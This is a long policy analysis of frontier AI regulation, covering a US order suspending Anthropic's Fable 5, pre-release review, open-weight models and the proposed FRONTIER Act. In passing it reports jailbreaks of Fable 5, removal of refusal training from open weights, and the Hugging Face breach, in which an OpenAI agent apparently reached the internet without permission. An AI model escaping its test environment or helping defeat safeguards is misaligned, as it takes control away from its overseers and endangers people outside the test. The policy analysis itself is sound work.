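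The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. As Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so some of the disruption to users continued after the order ended.

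### Who lost and who gained

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over losing access to Anthropic's Fable model, which it called the latest tool at the centre of its development. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the suspension also weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries.

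The order's protective effect is less clear. Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but a group of security leaders made much the same claim in an open letter. If they are right, the order protected few people from Fable 5. Mythos 5 was more dangerous, and the order may have reduced the risk that a trusted user would pass on access to it, though the public accounts describe only a fear of this and no known case.

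The order's legality is still uncertain. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that users receive answers from Fable 5 but never see its weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has "exported" the model to them. Legion's lawsuit might have settled the question, but the company dropped it once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

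The order shows that the government can take a model out of worldwide use in an afternoon without a new law. It also shows that a restriction on some users can become a restriction on all users if the developer can't tell which ones it covers. But the 19-day episode was too short to measure how direct rules affect innovation, and nobody knows what attackers would have done with the models in that time or which flaws defenders would have repaired. The order is also a poor guide to pre-release review under a statute, because it came after release and applied no published test.

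### How much a review would delay

Frontier models go out of date quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Since February 2024, the median model to top that index has stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 30-day review like the one in Representative Gottheimer's bill would take up about 60% of that time, and with the bill's one extension it would last longer than the full seven weeks.

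The table compares possible delays with three measures. The second column uses that seven-week median. The third uses the pace Epoch AI has measured since September 2024, 14 index points a year. The last uses Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and it assumes that Chinese developers would face no similar delay.

| Delay to release | Share of a seven-week lead | Index points of progress that users wait for | What is left of a seven-month lead over China |
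|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20% | 0.4 | Over six and a half months |
| 30 days | 61% | 1.2 | About six months |
| 60 days | 122% | 2.3 | About five months |

The harm from a 30-day wait is smaller than the second column suggests. If every leading developer had to wait 30 days, each would release its model a month later and most would keep their place in the order. A developer would lose its lead only to a rival that was exempt or reviewed faster. A model can also lose the top place to a newer one from the same developer, as when OpenAI's o1 directly followed its o1-mini on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models.

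The smallest gap Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models was four months, and a 60-day delay would halve it. But if every release came 60 days late, the public would stay 60 days behind, unless the lost sales or experience also slowed research.

A review also does not have to add its full length to the schedule, because it can run alongside the developer's own tests. Suppose a developer plans four weeks of safety tests after training a model. If it gives the reviewer the model on the first day, a 30-day review delays the release by two days and a 60-day review by 32. Developers already work this way. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

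That saving depends on the reviewer accepting a model that is still changing. If each late correction restarted the 30 days, developers would either wait longer or stop making corrections. A reviewer who accepted a crude but cautious filter would also cause much less delay than one who insisted on a precise one. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology questions and refined it later, because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

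The number of reviewers could matter more than any formal deadline. Axios reports that OpenAI said the government reviews of its model in 2026 were not sustainable. Sexton supports mandatory review but considers CAISI, the government's testing centre, too small to assess models systematically.

### Costs for smaller companies

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements. Checking that the system complied would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimates are for finished products, so they are a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a frontier model.

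Sexton proposes giving CAISI at least $100 million a year. If ten frontier developers funded this through equal fees, each would owe roughly $10 million a year, on top of its own staff and security costs. That fee would be about 0.015% of the $65 billion that Herrera and Nolan report Anthropic recently raised, but 20% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue.

Revenue thresholds keep that burden away from small firms. At California's threshold of $500 million, a $10 million fee would be 2% of revenue. But a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe the whole fee. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid this jump. Revenue is also a weak measure of danger, because a new laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet could train a very capable model and remain below the threshold.

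Rules on developers can also burden companies that only use their models. National Law Review warned that a business with foreign staff might have to control every internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. A start-up like Legion probably lacks the compliance department that a large bank has for such work, and a threshold based on the developer's revenue would not help the start-up.

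### Rules that age or miss their target

A compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year is above the usual American threshold of 10^26. In two years, a company could build an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not apply to it.

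Companies can also avoid the threshold on purpose. A developer could stop training just below it and instead give the model more time to work on each answer. Another method is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model may need far less training than the original. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities this way.

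A legislature could lower the threshold to cover these models, but a lower threshold would also cover ordinary models from companies that can less easily afford to comply. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting policymakers change the metric as well as the threshold. That would help, but developers would be less certain in advance whether a planned model was covered.

Rules that apply only at release don't cover incidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach. They could also make such incidents slightly more likely. If a developer has to wait 60 days to sell a model, it has 60 more days when it can use the model only internally, where the public and most researchers can't observe it.

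The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is meant to close this gap. Sexton explains that a licensed private evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict a model still in development. The June order also covered internal use, but only by Anthropic's foreign employees, and an employee's nationality doesn't affect whether an agent will escape from a test.

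Security checklists also become outdated because attackers read them. Suppose Congress had responded to the June episode by requiring every developer to install a filter against Amazon's jailbreak. Companies would have complied, attackers would have looked for another technique, and the rule would then have needed a rewrite, as the prescriptive pipeline directive did.

A standard can also be impossible to meet. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, although many experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. That standard would keep every frontier model off the market if officials applied it consistently, and applying it to only one company would give them grounds to block whichever model they chose.

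### What defenders lose

The ability to find a software flaw helps both attackers and the engineers who have to repair it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the open letter, said the White House was worried about Fable 5's ability to produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on such a demonstration, and defenders use it to decide what to fix first. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that, according to Stamos, only the Mythos models could turn these demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

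The letter argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. More than 100 people signed, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Many signers work for security companies, which want good tools to sell or use, but they are also well placed to judge what the tools can do. Their argument is strong for Fable 5, if similar abilities were available elsewhere. It is weaker as a general objection to holding back models. A model with unique abilities could help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and a hospital may take months to install a patch.

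Time is the main consideration because, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Keeping a dangerous model from the public may therefore keep attackers from downloading something similar for only about four months. That delay is useful if defenders have the restricted model and use it to repair their systems, but mostly wasted if the rule shuts them out as well. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

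This is a good argument for giving trusted defenders access before the public, as Sexton proposes and the June 2 executive order encourages. Anthropic had already done this in April, when it gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 organisations and later to about 40 more. The export-control order interrupted that arrangement, and none of Mythos 5's users regained access for two weeks.

One difficulty with early access is that someone must decide whom to trust. The dispute over Anthropic's list of users was about this decision. A short list reduces the risk of theft and misuse, but it favours large American companies over foreign hospitals and small software projects, whose flaws attackers can exploit just as easily.

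### Rules that protect large companies

A company that helps write the rules may shape them to suit itself. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their rivals. Anthropic does campaign for regulation, and it could afford costs that would stop a smaller competitor.

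In response to the June order, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, and officials had no agreed scale in June. But by Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak, it would have scored low on the first criterion. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks day and night. If a law adopted the scale and required such a team, a company with 50 employees would find it much harder to comply than Anthropic would.

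All this suggests motive and opportunity for capture, but doesn't show that capture occurred. The June order hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, and the American state laws place most of their duties on the largest developers. Sexton worries more about favouritism by officials. He notes that OpenAI received no such order, though GPT-5.5 has similar capabilities to Fable 5. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

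Regulatory capture and favouritism are harder if a public agency publishes its tests and applies them to every covered developer. Companies must still contribute to the tests because they understand the models best, but smaller developers and independent researchers should be able to comment before the tests become compulsory.

### The case against pre-approval

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes any requirement for government approval before an AI model is released. Castro made its case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, while the White House was still considering an executive order on frontier models. He rejects the comparison with medicines because AI models are information products, and the United States has long refused to make publishers seek permission to publish. He expects reviews to be slow, noting that safety reviews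 of new aircraft take five to nine years. He also argues that officials would use approval for political ends, and that foreign and open-weight models would escape the rule. He thinks the deeper problem is that important systems run on insecure software, so he wants the government to help repair it and give CAISI more money for voluntary testing.

The comparison with publishing works better for a model that answers questions than for one that acts, because an agent can break into another company's servers, which no book can do. Gottheimer's bill lets the developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, so Castro's warning about delay is less persuasive than it would be if Congress proposed an open-ended review like the one for aircraft.

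The events of June suggest that Castro was right about politics. But the government acted then without an approval law, so rejecting such a law does not remove the danger. Voluntary testing has the same weakness. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the voluntary executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has tools to limit models whose developers don't follow the order. A company that faces export controls for declining to cooperate has little choice. This strengthens Sexton's case for a statute with known criteria.

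The evidence partly supports Castro on foreign competition. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, so American rules would reach the most capable models first. That advantage lasts only months. Review is therefore easier to defend for the few models that go well beyond what is already available, and a rule limited to them would not affect most developers. The rule could set an outcome-based standard, requiring that a model give attackers no serious new help but letting the developer choose its safeguards.

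Castro also leaves out how much a serious accident could slow innovation. The American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted about 600 days. If an AI accident led to a ban of similar length on a model, a review that delayed each release by 30 days would save time overall only if it cut the chance of such a ban by at least five percentage points per model. A cut that large would be hard to achieve if accidents are rare. If the review ran alongside the developer's own tests and added only two days, a cut of about a third of a percentage point would be enough. An even smaller cut would be enough if an accident at one company led the government to restrict other companies' models too.

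## What would each approach do to open-weight models and open research?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. It gives up these powers when it publishes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone can then remove the safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody can monitor them. This makes both approaches harder to apply, because a developer has to be able to see incidents to meet a notification duty and to stop them for a shutdown power to work.

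The same loss of control benefits honest users. AISI notes that they can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it, because the provider can't change or retire their copy. If Legion, the legal software company that lost access to Fable 5 in June, had built on downloaded weights, the government's order to Anthropic would not have interrupted its work.

### One misuse under three rules

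Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a capable model in March. In May, a criminal group downloads a copy, spends a few thousand dollars training it to stop refusing harmful requests, and runs it on rented servers. In June, the group uses it to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom, but nobody is hurt.

A reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery of an attack might never start. The hospital notices the attack first and may never learn that the attackers used AI, or whose model they used. The developer has no logs because the attackers' copy never contacted its servers. Even if investigators told the developer, California's S.B. 53 would not require a report, since nobody died or was injured and the model did not deceive its developer. Representative Moran's bill comes closer to covering this case because it would make a covered developer report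 that its model could materially help with serious cyberattacks. That duty depends on the developer's test results, so it could work as well for open models as for closed ones.

**A pre-release review.** Under Representative Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have examined the model before March, provided that the Commerce Department's regulations covered it. Of the three measures, only this one could have kept the model from the criminals. But AISI warns that people with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse requests, so the NSA would have to test the model with its refusals removed. If it found a serious hacking ability, filters and customer bans would not help, and the developer would have to weaken the ability itself or keep the weights private. If the NSA missed its deadline and a danger came to light a month after release, the developer could not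 withdraw an open model as it could a closed one.

**A shutdown order** under the AI Kill Switch Act might not apply to an open-weight model, because the Act covers only systems that earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year, and a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them. If the Act did apply, the developer could switch off the version it hosts, but this would cut off its own customers while criminals could keep running their own copies. Websites could stop distributing the weights, but people who already had them could still share them.

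### The dispute over S.B. 1047

California's legislature faced these problems in 2024 with S.B. 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version counted a model's capability as hazardous even if it would appear only after someone fine-tuned the model (trained the finished model further on new data). Critics feared that developers would have to switch off copies on other people's computers and be held responsible for changes that strangers had made. Kevin McKinley of Meta, which publishes the Llama models, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company was concerned about the bill's effect on innovation, particularly in open source.

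Transformer's *Wiener* reports that the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, promised amendments on both points. The shutdown problem was easy to fix. In June 2024, the California State Assembly assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch", but the definition of a full shutdown still included any "covered model", without specifying whose. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), fully met the objection by limiting the duty to training and to models "controlled by a developer".

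The amendments only partly settled who would be responsible for modified models. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model would have had no duties under the bill, and no agency could have lowered that threshold. This would have protected nearly everyone who adapts open models, but the companies that publish them would still have had to explain in detail how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

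The bill did limit that responsibility. Its ban on risky releases applied only to critical harm, on the scale of mass casualties, so the hypothetical hospital attack would probably not have counted. The definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But the bill was untidily drafted, and its list of "derivatives", read literally, included copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million and omitted the far more common ones fine-tuned for less.

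Critics were still not satisfied. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models", and eight members of Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The bill still burdened publishers, who cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with their models. But any rule that applies before release has to place some of that burden on the publisher, since only the publisher can stop a dangerous model from spreading. After the veto, legislators also weakened their approach to shutdown. According to the California State Assembly, a committee version of S.B. 53 would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control.

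### Europe's exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of its requirements. They don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or write guidance for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

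These exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Under the Act's reasoning, publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information that the paperwork would provide, but it does not make a powerful model less dangerous. Providers of systemic-risk models therefore have the same safety, security and reporting duties whether or not they publish the weights. According to the Act's preamble, an early warning to the authorities is especially valuable before an open release, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards.

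The European threshold of 10^25 training operations is the weak point, because several leading open models appear to fall below it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet the two models score within two points of each other on its capability index. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, but Kimi K2.5 would still be under the European threshold if it had used 70% more operations than estimated. The usual American threshold of 10^26 is more than 17 times the Kimi K2.5 estimate. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but this would do little to limit the spread of the weights unless it happened before they were public.

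### American policy since 2024

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

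The present administration supports open weights more actively. A White House official described its policy as "strong support", according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried in November 2026 (*Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). Unnamed sources told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that the voluntary government tests that followed the June executive order don't apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply. Such a review could protect the public only from the next version, since the government could not recall the one already published.

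Both sides of the American debate have money at stake. In a letter signed by companies including Microsoft and Palantir, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Widespread use of open models increases demand for Nvidia's chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied that capable open models could help people use public information to develop biological weapons. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions would currently do more harm to innovation and liberty than open models do to security. That is plausible for today's weaker open models but harder to defend for an open model as capable as the best closed ones, because nobody could withdraw such a model if the judgement proved wrong.

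The government is much less friendly to Chinese open models. An order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota introduced in October, would bar all Chinese open-weight models from government devices, according to MeriTalk. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The administration is considering whether to make companies publicly disclose their use of the models. This duty would fall on the businesses that run the models, which at least know they are running them. It would protect their customers and the government's own networks but would not affect criminals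 who download the same weights.

The Manhattan Institute's recent *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes combining risk review with open release. AI companies would get an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

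### How much time a rule on closed models can buy

Rules that cover only closed models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability until open models catch up. Epoch AI and AISI have both estimated how long that takes.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, main estimate | General capability, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, stricter method | The same | 6 months |
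| AISI, short tasks | 70 hacking exercises | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, long tasks | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |

Epoch AI's main estimate of the lag favors open models because it counts one as having caught up when its score is no longer significantly below a closed model's, while the stricter method requires a higher score. Epoch AI says its method may still understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers keep some of their best models unreleased. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was one of these unreleased models.

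AISI's estimates may err slightly the other way, because it did not try to get the best performance out of the open models. It considers its long tasks weaker evidence, since it has few of them and the simulated networks have no staff or software to defend them. AISI and Epoch AI also disagree about the trend. The lag AISI measured was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed, while Epoch AI's has grown from an average of three months.

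Neither average predicts when open models will match a sudden advance. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. AISI warns against adding four to seven months to that date, which would put open equivalents between August and November. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at attacking software but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks.

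The delay is most useful if trusted defenders can use the closed model in the meantime. Suppose instead that a review keeps the model from everyone for 60 days. If open developers make progress independently, their version still arrives on the original date, and defenders' four-month head start shrinks to about two months. If open developers depend on distilling the closed model, they have to wait too, and defenders keep the full four months. The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. If so, controlling access to closed models would also slow open ones.

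The models attackers eventually get may also be cheap to run. AISI's long test cost about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

### What export controls did to security research

In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, agreed to control systems that create or operate "intrusion software" and the technology for developing it. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. But researchers who look for software flaws in order to fix them use many of the same techniques and exchange the same information.

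The conflict became obvious in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to put the agreement into effect. Exports to every country except Canada would have needed a licence. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software company or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google said it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Because of the legal complexity, Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers would have demonstrated flaws for companies to fix.

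The Commerce Department dropped its proposal and returned to the negotiations. In December 2017, the members agreed to exempt information exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to cyber incidents. The American version, with a broad exception for legitimate security work, took effect only in March 2022. The original definition described a technique, although its drafters were worried about particular buyers, and correcting it took more than eight years. A rule on AI models that restricted "offensive cyber capabilities" without a similar exemption could repeat the mistake, especially if it covered outside researchers as well as developers.

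### Whether reporting makes developers publish less

A notification duty doesn't restrict research, but it could make companies more cautious about publishing. Under Moran's bill, a developer would have seven days to report a finding that its model could materially help with serious cyberattacks. A paper published months later would show officials when the company learned of the finding, so lawyers would want to review it before publication. There is some evidence for this worry. Lawyers already discourage written findings after data breaches, and the White House task force publicly criticized Anthropic's October disclosures.

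Other evidence suggests that reporting duties are not the main cause of secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety, although no AI incident law applied to it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The criteria changed between editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. S.B. 53's duties began only in January 2026, so they can't have caused that decline, though the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun in August 2025.

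Some duties increase what the public can read. S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and S.B. 1047 would have required them to publish redacted safety protocols. A company that must tell the government about an incident also has less to gain from hiding it from everyone else. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face breach in August, when S.B. 53 was in force, but Hugging Face had already published its own, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. There is too little evidence to show whether reporting duties increase or reduce publication overall. To reduce the risk of discouraging publication, a law could give developers credit for publishing promptly and keep a published paper from counting as an admission of fault.

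Direct rules threaten outside research more if they lead developers to keep their weights private. AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a safe harbour that would protect outside evaluators from legal action when they test closed models. That would help researchers who study a model's answers, but those who examine or alter the weights would still need the developer's permission.

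## Can notification and direct rules be combined?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would combine incident notification and direct rules in one federal law. Developers would report incidents to the Commerce Department, independent assessors would examine the largest companies, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. In a statement from Trahan's office, Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin called the breach the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

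The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Its audit and transparency rules would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers only frontier safety, limits state law more narrowly and has no expiry date.

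### Three tiers of developer

Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers above it in the table. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report incidents; publish a report on each new model |
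| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pass an annual audit; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

A new laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would have to report incidents, which is an improvement on laws that depend on revenue alone. It would still escape the audits, because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. The thresholds will also work less well as training becomes more efficient, because Commerce could raise them but not lower them.

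### From a report to an order

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's, but it doesn't require death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control to count. The developer in the earlier example would therefore have to report the contractor's theft even if nobody had used the weights.

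The Hugging Face breach would probably count too, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear when OpenAI would have had to report it. If the term covers any agent that reaches the internet without permission, OpenAI should have reported in late May, when one of its teams saw this happen. If it covers only agents that the developer cannot stop, the duty might never have arisen, since OpenAI could switch its agents off. The FRONTIER Act has no general exclusion for structured tests, unlike Representative Lieu's shutdown bill, so it is more likely to cover the breach.

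After a report from a very large developer, the bill provides a route to an emergency order:

1. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, reviews the report and may order an extra assessment.
2. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
3. The Secretary may issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
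4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

The Secretary could also act against any frontier developer without waiting for an assessor. The orders could cover training and internal use, which Representative Gottheimer's pre-release review would not cover. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

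The bill does not require the Secretary to make a decision after receiving a referral, so it could fail as the FAA did between the two 737 MAX crashes.

The threshold for an order is also much higher than the threshold for a report. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might reveal serious weaknesses without coming near that level. The assessor could recommend repairs, and a very large developer would have 14 days to explain what it intended to do. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, though Commerce's regulations might.

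The protections against overreach are uneven. A developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore suspend a model for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. That is more than twice as long as Anthropic was without Fable 5.

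The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, because the government could argue that its stated concern, foreign military access, is a different ground for restricting a model.

### Who would do the checking

An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could still pass this audit, so for very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also check whether the framework is good enough.

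The standard for "good enough" is hard to apply. A model's expected benefits must outweigh the expected harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits but could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% expects a loss of $1 billion and approves the safeguards, while one who puts it at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and rejects them. Nobody has enough experience of such events to say which estimate is right.

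Fathom, which advocates independent verification, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of assessors. Fathom's chief executive wants assessors to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill would shield them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. They could lose their licences if models they had approved proved unsafe. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient assessor might keep its licence for years and get more work from developers, who choose and pay their assessors.

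Public testers avoid that conflict of interest and can use classified information, but the government's testing centre, CAISI, has only about $15 million a year. Broadband Breakfast reports that the June draft would have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years, which matches the $100 million a year that Sexton recommends. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, and the only money the Act provides comes from registration fees, which would cover the cost of the register.

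The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations and set up the reporting channel, and would also have to license assessors and review every developer's incident report. Five very large developers would produce at least ten assessments a year, which a small expert office could manage. Hiring the experts would be harder, because the government would compete for them with the assessors and the developers.

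A sensible division would have CAISI run the tests that need classified information and have private assessors check companies' internal controls and network security. CAISI could repeat a sample of the private assessments to catch lenient ones. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to check earlier findings, but another private assessor would carry it out.

One clause could discourage the government from developing expertise. If the Secretary has published methods for judging a danger, a technical assessment using those methods must come before the finding that supports a final order. A Secretary who has published none can skip the assessment. Congress should require the Secretary to publish methods, since developers need to know the tests in advance.

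### Federal and state law

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The July bill limits pre-emption to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. Despite the word "new", the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names existing laws as targets: California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315.

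That version would leave gaps. If it became law on March 1, 2027, state reporting duties could lapse that day, while Commerce would have until August 28 to open its reporting channel. Even if Commerce licensed the first assessor on August 28, very large developers would have another year to hire one. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office.

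The second gap concerns smaller models. The limit on states protects developers of any AI model, but the federal duties begin only above 10^26 operations. A developer just below that threshold would have no federal duty to report incidents, and a state could not impose one. The three subjects covered by the limit do not obviously include required security measures or shutdown capability, so the bill could remove the states' lighter rules while leaving them free to adopt heavier ones.

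On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes the clause to a floor, so it would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

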